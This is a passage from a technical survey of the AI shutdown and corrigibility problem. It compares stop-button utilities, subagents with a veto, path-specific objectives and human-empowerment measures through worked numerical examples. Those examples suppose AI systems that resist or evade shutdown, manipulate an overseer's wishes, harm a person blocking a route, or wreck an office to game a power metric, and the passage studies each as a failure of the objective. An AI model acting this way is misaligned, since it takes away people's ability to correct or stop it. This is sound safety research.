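Soares later described the idea as essentially equivalent to one already known at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked on the shutdown problem. In MIRI's version, a hidden variable determines whether the AI should stop. Once someone presses the button, the AI acts as if the variable were "true", but it doesn't treat the button as evidence about the variable. In tailcalled's version, the AI does treat the button as evidence but believes it can't influence whether anyone presses it. This gives the AI a reason to keep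 the button, but the belief is further from the truth and easier to overturn.

### When nothing sets the wish

Soares's deeper objection concerns what happens after training. In every training episode, something outside the AI's control sets the person's wishes. In a real office, the AI might flood the floor, and a minute later the person would want it stopped. A capable AI would notice that the person's wishes depend on its conduct. It might conclude that training is over and that its utility function doesn't cover this situation. Soares imagines it preparing for the outside interventions to resume and preventing a shutdown in the meantime.

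Tailcalled replied that training removes any signal that the AI affects people's wishes. Training changes a neural network in small steps that each improve its score. Since the AI's behavior never affects anyone's wishes during training, no step would lead it to act as if it did.

Soares answered that general reasoning learned elsewhere would fill the gap. People invented condoms with an intelligence that had evolved for other reasons. Similarly, an AI that learns to run a factory also learns how physical causes work, including that its action may be the cause when something stable suddenly changes after it acts. Such an AI would find it very strange if people's wishes were an exception. Tailcalled thought a network could learn the exception, since every episode confirms it. The AI would also stop so soon after the first request that it would see little evidence to the contrary.

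Tailcalled's argument shows that training doesn't reward influencing people's wishes, but it doesn't establish what the network will believe, because a belief can come from skills that training rewards for other reasons. Soares makes it plausible that a capable AI would work out the truth, but he doesn't show that it would then resist, since the network might have learned a habit of stopping on request. He is right that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour here. Neither had experimental evidence.

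A designer could try to avoid the dispute with counterfactual planning, in which the AI would know that people react to it and still plan as if they didn't. But its plans would have to cover days when people visibly react, and in the planning model, such days would be extraordinary coincidences.

### The meal planner

In December 2021, tailcalled conceded in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* that Soares's argument was a strong challenge to using the method beyond the stop button. The example is again the AI that orders food for a meetup. In each training episode, a random draw selects a food, and people mention at random moments that they want it, giving random reasons. The AI scores well if they get that food. It listens to them because what they say is its only evidence about the draw.

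At a real meetup, the AI suggests beef, and a guest immediately explains why she objects to eating it. It suggests tuna, and another guest objects. One objection might be a coincidence, but after several it is much more likely that the guests are reacting to the suggestions. In that case, their remarks don't come from a hidden draw, so an AI that cares only about the draw has no reason to listen to them.

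Such coincidences also occur in training, so an AI that ignores the guests after them loses some of its score, but very little. Suppose each suggestion has an independent 1/10 chance that an objection happens to follow it. The probability of five objections in a row is then 1/100,000. If the score lies between 0 and 1, an AI that ignores everyone after five objections in a row loses at most 0.00001 on average. It would go wrong in about ten of a million training episodes. But suppose real guests object to nine out of ten suggestions. The first five suggestions then all meet objections with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so a policy that is almost perfect in training would fail at most real meetups.

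Listening to the guests still scores highest under the objective. An AI that maximised it exactly would treat the objections as evidence about the draw, whether after five coincidences or fifty. But training only approximates the best policy, and a penalty of 0.00001 barely affects what the AI learns. Its behaviour after the fifth objection therefore depends mostly on habits it learned in other situations, and Soares expected this to cause trouble.

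Tailcalled concluded from this that whenever an objective averages over many possible situations, the real one should have the same statistical properties as the rest and shouldn't require an astronomical coincidence. Scoring the AI on its worst case instead of its average would give rare sequences full weight, but it would give the same weight to absurd ones, such as guests asking for a different dish whenever the food arrives. Tailcalled rejected this option because the worst cases would probably be extreme and unhelpful.

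People's reactions cause less trouble for the stop button because the AI needs only one bit of information from them. It can stop at the first sign that someone wants it to, even if that person then changes their mind. A meal-planning AI has to keep taking corrections. Ten yes-or-no corrections can form 1,024 different sequences, and twenty can form more than a million. Training would have to give enough weight to every sequence that real people are likely to produce.

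### Conditioning on natural wishes

Tailcalled later suggested a repair that uses the wishes people form on their own as well as interventions. The idea is that the person should have control both when she naturally wants the AI to stop and when she naturally wants it to run. For each natural wish h, let

C(h) = E[B(H = stop) + V(H = run) | she naturally wants h].

The AI then maximises C(stop) + C(run). On a day when she already wants it to stop, do(H = stop) changes nothing, so B depends on how she actually behaves, including how she reacts to the AI. The same is true of V on days when she wants it to run. Half of the objective therefore concerns realistic days, and a series of reactions no longer counts as a rare coincidence.

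The difficulty is that whether a person naturally wants to stop the AI depends on what the AI does. Tailcalled considered an AI that takes control of the button and very publicly starts mass-producing paper clips. C(run) measures how well V does if people don't want to stop the AI even then. The best explanation for their not wanting to might be that a black hole has swallowed the Earth, which would be bad for V. The AI would therefore avoid alarming people, but for a reason that tailcalled didn't consider sane. Tailcalled suspected that the AI might gain in other ways by influencing people, but couldn't immediately construct a case.

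Suppose a lottery ticket wins with probability 0.1, and V is 10 if it wins and 0 if it loses. If the person's natural wish to run or stop the AI has nothing to do with the ticket, V averages 1 under each condition, for a total of 2. Now suppose the AI keeps her content when the ticket wins and frightens her when it loses, so that she wants the AI stopped only after a loss. V is then 10 given that she wants the AI to run and 0 given that she wants it to stop. The total rises from 2 to 10, although the ticket is no more likely to win. If the button works, B stays the same, so the AI gains by frightening her whenever the ticket loses, which happens 90% of the time.

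This is the same mistake as building an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. Weighting the two conditions by their actual probabilities would prevent it, since V would then average 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 whether or not the AI frightened her. But those weights also cancel the conditioning, so the objective is again the expected value of B(H = stop) + V(H = run).

### Reactions the agent can't optimise

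In a comment on *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled proposed another repair, which lets people in the counterfactuals react to the AI's policy but stops the AI from taking advantage of this. Let u(x, y) be the score for following policy x when people react as they would to policy y. The designer simulates people's reactions to y, adjusts them so that people either do or don't try to stop the AI, and scores x under those reactions. The AI looks for the best x while y stays fixed. The designer then replaces y with the new policy and repeats.

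An agent that ignores some of the effects of its choices in this way is known as myopic. The process ends only when it reaches a policy π that is the best response to itself, so that

u(π, π) = max_p u(p, π).

This is a game-theoretic equilibrium. *IID vs Myopia* notes that describing myopic behaviour requires such a notion, not just simple maximisation.

A deterministic equilibrium, meaning a deterministic policy that is the best response to people expecting it, may not exist. Suppose the AI can work in the front office or the back office, and a person waits for it wherever it usually works. It works best undisturbed, so u(x, y) is 1 if the office it works in, x, differs from the office where she expects it, y, and 0 otherwise. Whichever office she expects, the other one is better, so repeated updates switch between them forever. By contrast, a utility function over a finite set of policies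 always has an optimal policy.

The AI could choose an office at random with even odds. Both offices would then be equally good, so this policy is an equilibrium. But the update process never reaches this policy, because it keeps switching from one office to the other.

*Transforming myopic optimization to ordinary optimization* describes a way to turn a myopic problem into an ordinary one with optima at the equilibria of the first. For policies, tailcalled's version is

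u*(π) = u(π, π) − max_p u(p, π).

This can never be positive, and it is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium. In the example, both deterministic policies score 0 − 1 = −1. They are tied for the highest score, but neither solves the original problem. If the AI works in the front office with probability a, the score becomes

2a(1 − a) − max(a, 1 − a).

This is −0.28 when a is 0.7 and rises to zero at a = ½. So if random policies are allowed, the substitute finds the equilibrium, and a learner can approach it gradually.

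But an AI that maximises u* has a reason to influence people again. Suppose it can either work openly, which makes a person trust it, or provoke her into locking every cupboard. If she trusts it, it earns 9 by working openly but could earn 10 by cutting corners. If she locks everything away, it can earn at most 1.

| Policy | What it earns | The most it could earn, given her reaction | u* |
|---|---|---|---|
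| Work openly | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Provoke her | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The AI provokes her because doing so leaves it with no better alternative. Tailcalled had recognised that the substitute changes the problem, since the AI now optimises both arguments of u. The subtraction is meant to cancel this effect, but here it makes things worse.

### Two subagents with a veto

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) uses two negotiating subagents. Another forum post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, explains why lacking a preference between being shut down and continuing may not be enough. An AI without this preference could cause presses of the shutdown button on days when its work is going badly and prevent equally many on days when it is going well. The total number of presses would stay the same, but the person would no longer decide when they happen.

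In Wentworth and Lorell's design, one subagent pursues the AI's normal goal, u₁, and plans under do(button = unpressed). The other pursues a shutdown goal, u₂, and plans under do(button = pressed). Either subagent can veto any action, and the AI then takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

Each subagent expects the button to end up in the position that gives it control, so it expects to lose nothing by agreeing that the other may take over otherwise. Once the button's position is clear, the subagent that was right controls the AI. Until then, every action must be at least as good as the default for both goals. The shutdown subagent would therefore veto building a helper that can't be stopped, as long as u₂ makes such a helper worse than doing nothing. This is an advantage over the stop-button utility, which gives the AI no reason to make its helpers stoppable.

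Neither subagent thinks the AI can influence the button, so Wentworth and Lorell expect it not to try. They are less confident of this than of their other claims, because bets with outside agents might give the AI a motive. Their design sets the button rather than the wish, so it also has Taylor's two problems. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* points out that the AI will bet that the button is unrelated to anyone's attempt to press it, and could lose money to someone who knows better. One suggested fix is to add a third subagent that trades on accurate beliefs, but nobody in the discussion could say whether this would bring back a motive to influence the button.

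The motive to discourage resistance returns too. In the normal subagent's model, the person may press the button, find that it doesn't work and cut the power, so this subagent wants to talk her out of cutting the power. The shutdown subagent expects the button to work, so it has no reason to veto the conversation unless the conversation lowers u₂.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the design doesn't make the AI maintain the button or protect the people who operate it. An AI with the stop-button utility would repair a broken wire. In this design, both subagents benefit from an accurate reading of the button, but neither has a reason to make sure people can reach it.

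The vetoes may also prevent useful work. One commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* imagines an investment that costs 1 at the first step and earns 10 at every later step. If the shutdown subagent counts the initial cost as the other subagent does, it vetoes the investment, because it is certain that the AI will stop before earning anything. The reply was that u₂ needn't count costs and gains as u₁ does. But u₂ must also rank some useful action above doing nothing, or the AI will never act.

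More complex instructions increase the number of subagents that can veto a proposal. The design needs one subagent for each possible sequence of instructions, so ten yes-or-no instructions require 1,024 subagents. If each independently vetoes a proposal with probability 0.01, the chance that none of them vetoes it is about 1 in 30,000. The meal planner has a similar problem. A commenter on the proposal replies that neighbouring subagents might be similar enough to agree more often, at least when they differ only in the time of the press.

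*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* tests a standard bargaining rule that maximises the product of the two utilities. Suppose the shutdown utility is 0 if the AI ignores a press of the shutdown button and 1 otherwise, while the normal utility is 0.2 if the AI stops and 0.7 if it keeps running. The product is then 0.2 if the button is pressed and the AI obeys, and 0.7 if the button isn't pressed. With even odds of a press, the expected product is 0.45. If the AI can lower the chance of a press to 0.1, but doing so reduces its normal utility without a press from 0.7 to 0.65, the expected product is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.605, so it interferes. This shows that negotiation alone doesn't prevent manipulation, but the post doesn't present it as a refutation of Wentworth and Lorell, because it leaves out their interventions.

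### The missing experiments

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained agents on the stop-button utility or on any of these repairs. Commenters on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* discuss a 2019 simulation by Holtman in which an AI could create successors that resist shutdown but doesn't. The simulation tests a different correction to the utility function, and the commenters disagree about whether the accompanying proof is sound.

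In the comments on *Stop button*, tailcalled sketched a small test. An AI in a grid world would model a simulated person as someone who pursues a reward but often acts at random. The interventions would either reward or penalize her for pressing the stop button. To test Soares's objection, researchers could train the AI with these interventions, then remove them and let her react to what the AI does. They could then count how many times she reacts before the AI stops listening, and check whether more capable agents stop listening sooner.

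## Can an objective leave out influence on the person?

The stop-button utility and its variants give an AI a reason to do what a person wants. A more modest approach only removes the AI's reasons to change what she wants. Researchers who take this approach use diagrams to find which variables an agent could gain by influencing, then change the objective so that the agent gains nothing by influencing the person.

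### Incentives in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is the graph of a structural causal influence model, the kind of model Carey and Everitt use to study shutdown. Each node is a variable, and arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly affects. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices, utility nodes what it maximises, and chance nodes all other variables. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it decides.

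Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw such a diagram for a recommender system that picks posts for a user and gets utility from his clicks. The posts affect the clicks along two paths:

- posts → clicks,
- posts → opinions → clicks.

The designers want the system to use the first path, by showing the user things that interest him. They don't want it to use the second, for example by stirring up strong emotions because emotional users click more predictably.

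Koen Holtman gives a numerical example in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a 2021 forum post by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman. The system lines up five posts, and the user leaves as soon as he ignores a link. He clicks on each cat link with probability 0.5. He clicks on the first panda link with probability only 0.4, but doing so makes him a panda enthusiast who clicks on every panda link after that. Five cat posts get an average of 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁵ = 0.97 clicks, and five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2, so a system that maximises clicks shows pandas.

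To see how much of this comes from changing his opinions, suppose the system still shows pandas but the user keeps the opinions he would have had after seeing cats. The panda posts then get only 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵ = 0.66 clicks. The system therefore gains by influencing his opinions, and Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. Let X_d be the value that variable X would take if the agent made decision d, and let U_{X_d} be the utility if the agent kept its actual decision but X took the value X_d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

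E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both averages take into account what the agent knows when it decides. In the example, the two sides are 0.66 and 2.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to a utility node. The user's opinions are on such a chain, but the opinions he had before he saw any posts are not, because the system can't change the past, even if it would benefit from doing so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) had introduced the definition of this incentive to exclude such cases. Under an older definition, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way of doing so.

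There can be an incentive only if there is such a chain, whatever the equations are. When there is one, some equations with that diagram produce an incentive, but the diagram doesn't show whether the actual equations do or how strong the incentive is. According to a theorem in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention requires the same kind of chain, since an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies between its decision and its utility.

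Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model predicts what the user would click on with his original opinions, so the system gains nothing by changing them but still has a reason to show him posts he would like. The model's predictions must not reflect the effects of earlier posts, so the designers might train it on posts that users saw one at a time. Holtman objects that this would leave very little training data, and that the system would need an accurate model of each user's original opinions.

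### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this redesign into a general method for "delicate" variables, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. A user's political views are delicate because there may be no acceptable way to rank them. The mechanism that computes the agent's reward is delicate because an agent that altered it could also remove the penalty for altering it.

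The method has four steps:

1. Choose the delicate variable Z and a default action ā.
2. Predict Z_ā, the value Z would take if the agent took the default action.
3. For each possible action a, predict the utility if a had its usual effects on everything else but Z took the value Z_ā.
4. Take the action with the highest predicted utility.

The agent therefore maximises E[U(a, Z_ā)] instead of E[U(a, Z_a)]. If the agent will act again later, the designer also has to assume a policy for those actions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective creates no instrumental control incentive on Z, because its diagram has no path from the action to Z.

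For the recommender, let Z be the user's opinions and let the default be five cat posts.

| Posts | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2 | 0.66 |

The ordinary optimum is pandas and the path-specific optimum is cats. But if the designer had chosen pandas as the default, perhaps because the previous system showed them, the objective would score every choice as if the user had formed the opinions he would form after seeing pandas. Pandas would score 2, and cats would still score 0.97 if liking pandas doesn't affect his interest in cats. The system would therefore keep showing pandas and turning users into panda enthusiasts. An action that serves as its own default always keeps its full ordinary utility, so the method can't correct a manipulative default.

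Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default value from a policy the designers trust. If the designers can't simulate what that policy would do, they can use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or hold it at its current value. The default must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

The prediction in step 3 is also hard to test. Suppose the first post makes the user stay longer, and the longer stay affects both his clicks and his later opinions. We need to know how long he would stay after seeing the chosen post to calculate his clicks, and how long he would have stayed after the default post to calculate his opinions. No experiment can show him both posts under the same conditions, so beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't determine a path-specific effect. Designers can instead compute it in a simulator or make further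 assumptions. According to Carey, work by Carroll and colleagues (2022) identifies natural assumptions under which designers can infer enough about a user's opinions from gradual changes in his behaviour.

### Two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first test the method in a small simulated world where an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can clear the route by pushing the person into a river, which earns no reward in itself.

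An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and assumes that it will stay the same. On that assumption, the short way would stay blocked even after a push, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. In another version, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time and sometimes pushes the person by accident. When that happens, it takes the short way, which is now clear. This agent earns 1.43 on average. If 11 were subtracted for each push, it would average 0.9, while the ordinary agent, which pushes on purpose, would get −1. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a simple penalty would have worked just as well here. They intend the method for cases where nobody can write the penalty down.

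The second experiment uses an existing simulation of content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks recommend articles, and every ten steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst. Users who click return more often, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues treat the users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since they see nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They compare the networks using default preferences in place of the users' actual ones.

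The experiments test three defaults: the users' original preferences, the preferences that would have developed under random recommendations, and a rule that slightly strengthens each user's favourite topic at each step. Over 100 runs, all three slow the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy or changing how loyalty develops, and they add less than 15% to the training time. An older method, which moves the networks to different users at every step, seems to work at first because it slows learning. Later it makes the networks more accurate, and preferences drift further.

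But none of the three defaults stops the drift. Even random recommendations change preferences in this simulation, because users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, so it changes their preferences faster, whether or not its objective rewards this.

### Influence without an incentive

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to change it for the worse. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to making someone type a file's name before deleting it, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop anyone who wants to delete the file. Path-specific objectives suit variables with this kind of protection. Farquhar and colleagues also note that it is easy to show that a variable is unstable, by finding one harmless-looking behaviour that damages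 it, but hard to prove that it is stable.

The accidental effect can be large. Suppose the recommender can also show angry political posts. The user clicks on each link with probability 0.6, whatever his opinions are, but his first click changes his politics. Under the path-specific objective, five such posts get 0.6 + 0.6² + … + 0.6⁵ = 1.38 expected clicks, more than cats or pandas. The system therefore shows them and changes the views of 60% of its users, even though the objective gives it no incentive to change anyone's views.

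To cover such cases, Carey defines an impact incentive in the third chapter of his thesis, which extends *Agent Incentives* to the length of a journal paper. Let W be a variable, W^π the value it takes under policy π, and π′ a baseline policy. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π sometimes satisfies

δ(W^π, W^π′) > c,

where δ measures distance and c is a threshold. The definition asks whether optimal behaviour changes W, regardless of whether the change helps the agent. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when chains of arrows lead from the decision to W and from the decision to a utility node. The second chain doesn't have to pass through W. The path-specific recommender therefore passes the test for having no control incentive on opinions, but not the test for having no impact incentive on them. The impact test isn't very selective, since it flags every variable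 that an agent can affect, as long as the agent can also affect its utility.

One way to limit impact is to penalise it directly, with the objective U − λδ. If λ is 3, and δ is 1 when the user's opinions change and 0 otherwise, political posts score 1.38 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.42, pandas score 2 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8, and cats score 0.97, so the system shows cats. Such a penalty can also be easier to estimate, because a randomised trial is enough if the penalty compares the overall distribution of opinions under the two policies instead of each user's two possible opinions.

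Carey points out that penalizing a recommender when users' opinions move away from a baseline gives it an instrumental control incentive on those opinions, because it gains by keeping them near the baseline. He considers this appropriate if the designers want the recommender to protect users from outside propagandists. It is less appropriate for a person's wish about whether an AI should run. If the baseline is her current wish, and a newspaper article makes her want to stop the AI, the penalty gives the AI a reason to talk her out of stopping it. A path-specific objective would leave her free to change her mind.

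### Armstrong and Gorman's criticism

Armstrong and Gorman argue that an AI may keep manipulating people even after a designer has removed the incentive to do so. Their example is a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players to sell them equipment. A longsword and a flashy, expensive mace are equally good, and a new player knows this. If he loses to a strong opponent who uses the mace, he overrates it and buys one. The designer therefore scores each match by what the player would have bought if his ranking of the weapons hadn't changed.

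A match also teaches the player how to use the weapon he sees, and this knowledge affects what he buys too. The AI's data contain only two combinations of ranking and knowledge. Players who faced a sword keep their original ranking, know something about swords and buy a sword. Players who faced a mace prefer maces, know something about maces and buy a mace. The designer's objective requires predicting what a player would buy if he had learned about maces but kept his original ranking, and no such player exists.

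Two models fit the data equally well. In the first, ranking determines purchases, so this player buys the sword and the objective works as intended, while in the second, knowledge determines purchases, so he buys the mace. An AI with the second model expects mace opponents to increase mace sales even with the ranking held fixed, so it keeps choosing them. Ranking and knowledge carry much of the same information, so the AI can use one in place of the other.

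More varied data might include a few players with the missing combination, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then base its treatment of all players on the artist's taste.

One of Carey's co-authors agreed in a reply that an agent without a control incentive can still influence a variable as a side effect. The team renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. He seems right about this. With the correct causal model, the missing combination has a definite outcome, and the AI would predict it correctly. But we can't tell from ordinary data which model is correct, just as we can't tell from them how often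 both equations for control hold on the same day.

Holtman would add knowledge to the diagram and hold it fixed too. But he points out that each additional variable the designer holds fixed leaves the AI less able to sell anything, and that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to get the same result. Armstrong prefers counterfactuals about a future random event that the AI can't influence, as in his own method of utility indifference. Such an event shares no information with anything the AI does now, unlike a player's opinions or a person's wishes.

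### The same program in two diagrams

Whether an incentive exists also depends on what the diagram treats as the agent. Carey credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning. In this method, a program learns to estimate the reward each action will bring in each state, then picks the action with the highest estimate. In the example, the program acts once, its action changes the state of the world, and the new state determines its reward.

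If the whole program is the agent and the reward is its utility, arrows lead from the action through the new state to the reward, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on the new state. But we could treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent. Its utility is then the estimate, which depends on the original state and the action, so the new state is a side effect and there is no instrumental control incentive on it.

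The program and its behaviour are the same in both diagrams, and any harm it does to the new state may be equally effective at earning reward. Finding no incentive in the second diagram therefore gives a designer no reassurance. Carey hopes that more basic assumptions about causal mechanisms could settle which variables count as decisions, but says this needs further research.

### Indifference and obedience

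A path-specific objective doesn't make an AI do what a person wants, even with the right diagram, accurate predictions and a stable wish. In the earlier persuasion example, suppose the person is equally likely to want the AI to run or to stop, but wants it to run with probability 0.99 once it has talked to her. The stop button works with probability 0.95, and the default action is to say nothing to her. The first two columns of scores are for an AI that gets 1 for running and 0 for stopping, and the last column is for an AI with the matching utility.

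| What the AI does | Running, ordinary objective | Running, path-specific | Matching, path-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.975 |
| Persuades her, then complies | 0.9905 | 0.525 | 0.975 |
| Ignores her and runs | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the path-specific objective, the AI whose utility rewards running no longer gains from persuading the person. But it scores highest by ignoring her, so it has no reason to obey her wish either. The AI with the matching utility does obey, because its utility rewards matching her wish. The path-specific calculation removes the incentive to persuade her that this AI had under the ordinary version of that utility.

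The first AI lacks what Everitt and colleagues call a response incentive. An agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy makes its decision depend on that variable. They suggest that an AI should have one on its shutdown button. But a defiant AI would have one too, so a response incentive doesn't guarantee obedience.

The choice of default also affects the button. Suppose the designer fixes the person's wish at its current value, and she currently wants the AI to run. With the matching utility, complying, ignoring her and letting the wire break all score 1. The AI would try to stop if she changed her mind, much as the other agent took the short way once the person was in the river. Until then, it has no reason to keep her button working, but it would have one if the default made both wishes equally likely.

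Carey and Everitt find the same difference between utility indifference and Jessica Taylor's method, which they call causal indifference and classify as a path-specific objective. Taylor's method gives weight to both possible requests, so the AI stays able to shut down and avoids building helpers that can't be stopped. They prove that this method produces a shutdown instructable policy if some obedient policy exists and if every optimal policy is cautious and leaves the person vigilant when the penalty for failing to shut down is large enough.

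Vigilance is a strong assumption, because an AI that gains nothing by changing a person's wish also gains nothing by giving her information that would change it. Suppose the AI notices smoke in the server room, and the person would want it to stop if it told her. The objective calculates utility as if her wish were the same whether or not the AI warns her, so a warning scores no better than silence, and slightly worse if it takes any effort.

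## Can a person's power be the objective?

An AI that gains nothing by changing a person's wish has no reason to warn her about smoke in the server room. It may have one if its objective is her power, meaning the range of things she could bring about, because she can do more about the smoke if she knows about it. Such an objective also covers wishes she hasn't formed yet. But the designer has to choose a measure of power, and the main candidates give different results even for a button with two positions.

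### Empowerment in bits

The oldest of these measures is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in *Empowerment* in 2005 because they disliked having to design a new utility function for every case. It treats a person's actions as messages and the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end. The information that her action A carries about the later state S is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

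where H is uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Empowerment is the largest value this can take over all the ways she could distribute her actions:

E = max_{p(a)} I(A; S).

If she presses a working button half the time, the outcome is uncertain by one bit. Knowing what she did removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 1 bit. Her empowerment is 0 bits with a dead button. It is 1 bit again with a button that keeps the AI running when she presses it and halts the AI when she doesn't.

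Empowerment therefore measures how much she influences the outcome, whether or not it is the outcome she intends. She can learn to use the reversed button, but learning doesn't help if the AI reads her wish directly and does the opposite. The channel from wish to outcome also carries 1 bit in that case.

Using the maximum in the formula has an advantage because, as *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, points out, the distribution that attains it need not describe how the agent acts. Someone who is certain to want her AI running therefore still loses one bit when the wire breaks, and the AI can't raise the score by persuading her. Empowerment is also easy to estimate from trials in this case, since it depends only on the chance of each outcome after each action. The three buttons with 90% success rates, which fail by sticking or by reversing, all give her 0.53 bits. Unfortunately,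 a button that does what she wants only 10% of the time gives her the same amount.

### Influence over the wrong things

An assistant that can influence more than one button can also raise a person's empowerment in ways that are useless to her. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant connects a person to one of two control panels for three steps.

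The first panel has seven switches that affect nothing she could want. At each of three steps she can flip one switch or do nothing, so she has eight options, which gives 3 bits per step and 9 bits in total. The second panel lets her attain any one of four goals at any step. It allows only 13 outcomes (one of four goals at one of three steps, or no goal), so it gives her log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the first panel, which leaves her unable to attain any of her goals. Adding switches and steps widens the gap in bits without limit.

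Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations to see how often such measures agree in environments not designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, and gave a simulated person eight actions and five goals. They compared empowerment with "goal revelation", the information that events give an observer about which goal she was pursuing. The same state scored highest on both measures in 57.8% of environments. For goal revelation and a score based on how attainable her goals were, the figure was only 41.8%. These environments made agreement more likely, because every outcome was one of her goals and no interface was reversed.

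Heitzig also co-designed the goal-based measure that fares best in this paper, so the comparison isn't independent. A language model carried out the paper's derivations, but the example with the panels is small enough to check by hand.

### Power to replace the AI's policy

Alex Turner, who also proposed non-obstruction, applied the idea of empowerment to correcting an AI. His measure in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021) is

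max_{p(π_H)} I(π_H; π_AI,n | s, π_AI),

where π_H is the person's policy now, π_AI,n is the AI's policy at a later time n, s is the current state and π_AI is the AI's current policy. The calculation holds the state and the AI's current policy fixed, and varies the person's policy among those she is able to think of. If she could install any one of eight programs, the score is 3 bits.

On this measure, an AI scores zero, as it should, if it disables the terminal before she can reprogram it or manipulates her into installing the same program regardless of what she would otherwise have chosen. But it gets the maximum score if it adopts the opposite of whatever program she specifies, or if it kills her just before adopting the program she asked for.

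An AI with an ordinary stop button may score zero on Turner's measure. If its fixed policy is "halt when the signal arrives", it follows the same policy whether or not the person presses the button, unless we treat halting as a new policy. Turner offered the measure as a way to quantify one aspect of corrigibility, not as a solution, and thought it unsafe for a capable AI to optimise. *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* describes it as the same sort of approach as the stop-button utility and raises several problems, some of which are unsolved for both.

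### Acting on values she might have had

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, brought the person's aims into the measure in 2024. He draws two sets of values, v and v′, independently from a fixed distribution Q that favours simple values. In both terms of his formula, the world outside her actions responds as if her values were v′, and v judges the result:

power(x) = E[v(d) | she acts on v] − E[v(d) | she acts on v′].

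Here d is the result and x is the environment, which stays fixed along with Q. The first term is high only if the world responds to what she does, not merely to information about her from other sources.

In Harms's example, a queen values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, her power is about 31, and if they always do, it is about 57. If they read her face and serve her favourite food whatever she orders, her power is zero. This last result fits the idea that a person has power only if her actions matter. Sen would disagree, since his unconscious patient gets what she wants without acting.

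For the stop button, let getting her way be worth 1 and not getting it 0, and make the two wishes equally likely under Q. If a and b are again the success rates of the two wishes, the first term is (a + b)/2. The second is ½, because the values that judge the outcome have nothing to do with it. Her power is therefore

(a + b − 1)/2.

A working button scores ½, a dead one 0 and a reversed one −½, so this measure correctly distinguishes a working button from a reversed one. Here it ranks policies exactly as the stop-button utility does when both wishes have equal weight.

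The AI might reshape her values to raise this score, so Harms multiplied the AI's improvement in her power by a term that shrinks as her values move away from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He recognised that this would also discourage the AI from discussing the history of philosophy with her. It would even keep the AI from protecting her against other people's manipulation.

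A year later, Harms reported a much worse flaw. Suppose the AI can read her values from her face, and can also wreck the office, an outcome worth −1 whatever she wants. One possible policy is to wreck the office whenever her action matches her values and obey her action otherwise. When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel. When they differ, which happens half the time, the first term is 1 and the second is −1. The policy scores ½ × 2 = 1, while simple obedience scores ½. In reality her actions match her values, so this AI wrecks the office every day.

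The minus sign causes the trouble because it rewards the AI for making the second case as bad as possible. Without the second term, obedience scores 1 and wrecking scores 0. Harms considered dropping that term but worried that, if instructions were unclear, the AI might do whatever suited the most common values, such as gathering power until the person clarified them. He withdrew the formula and kept it only as a cautionary example.

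### Counting the goals she could attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, have no term to subtract. For each goal g that a person might have, let C(g) be the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, with some discount for delay. Her power is
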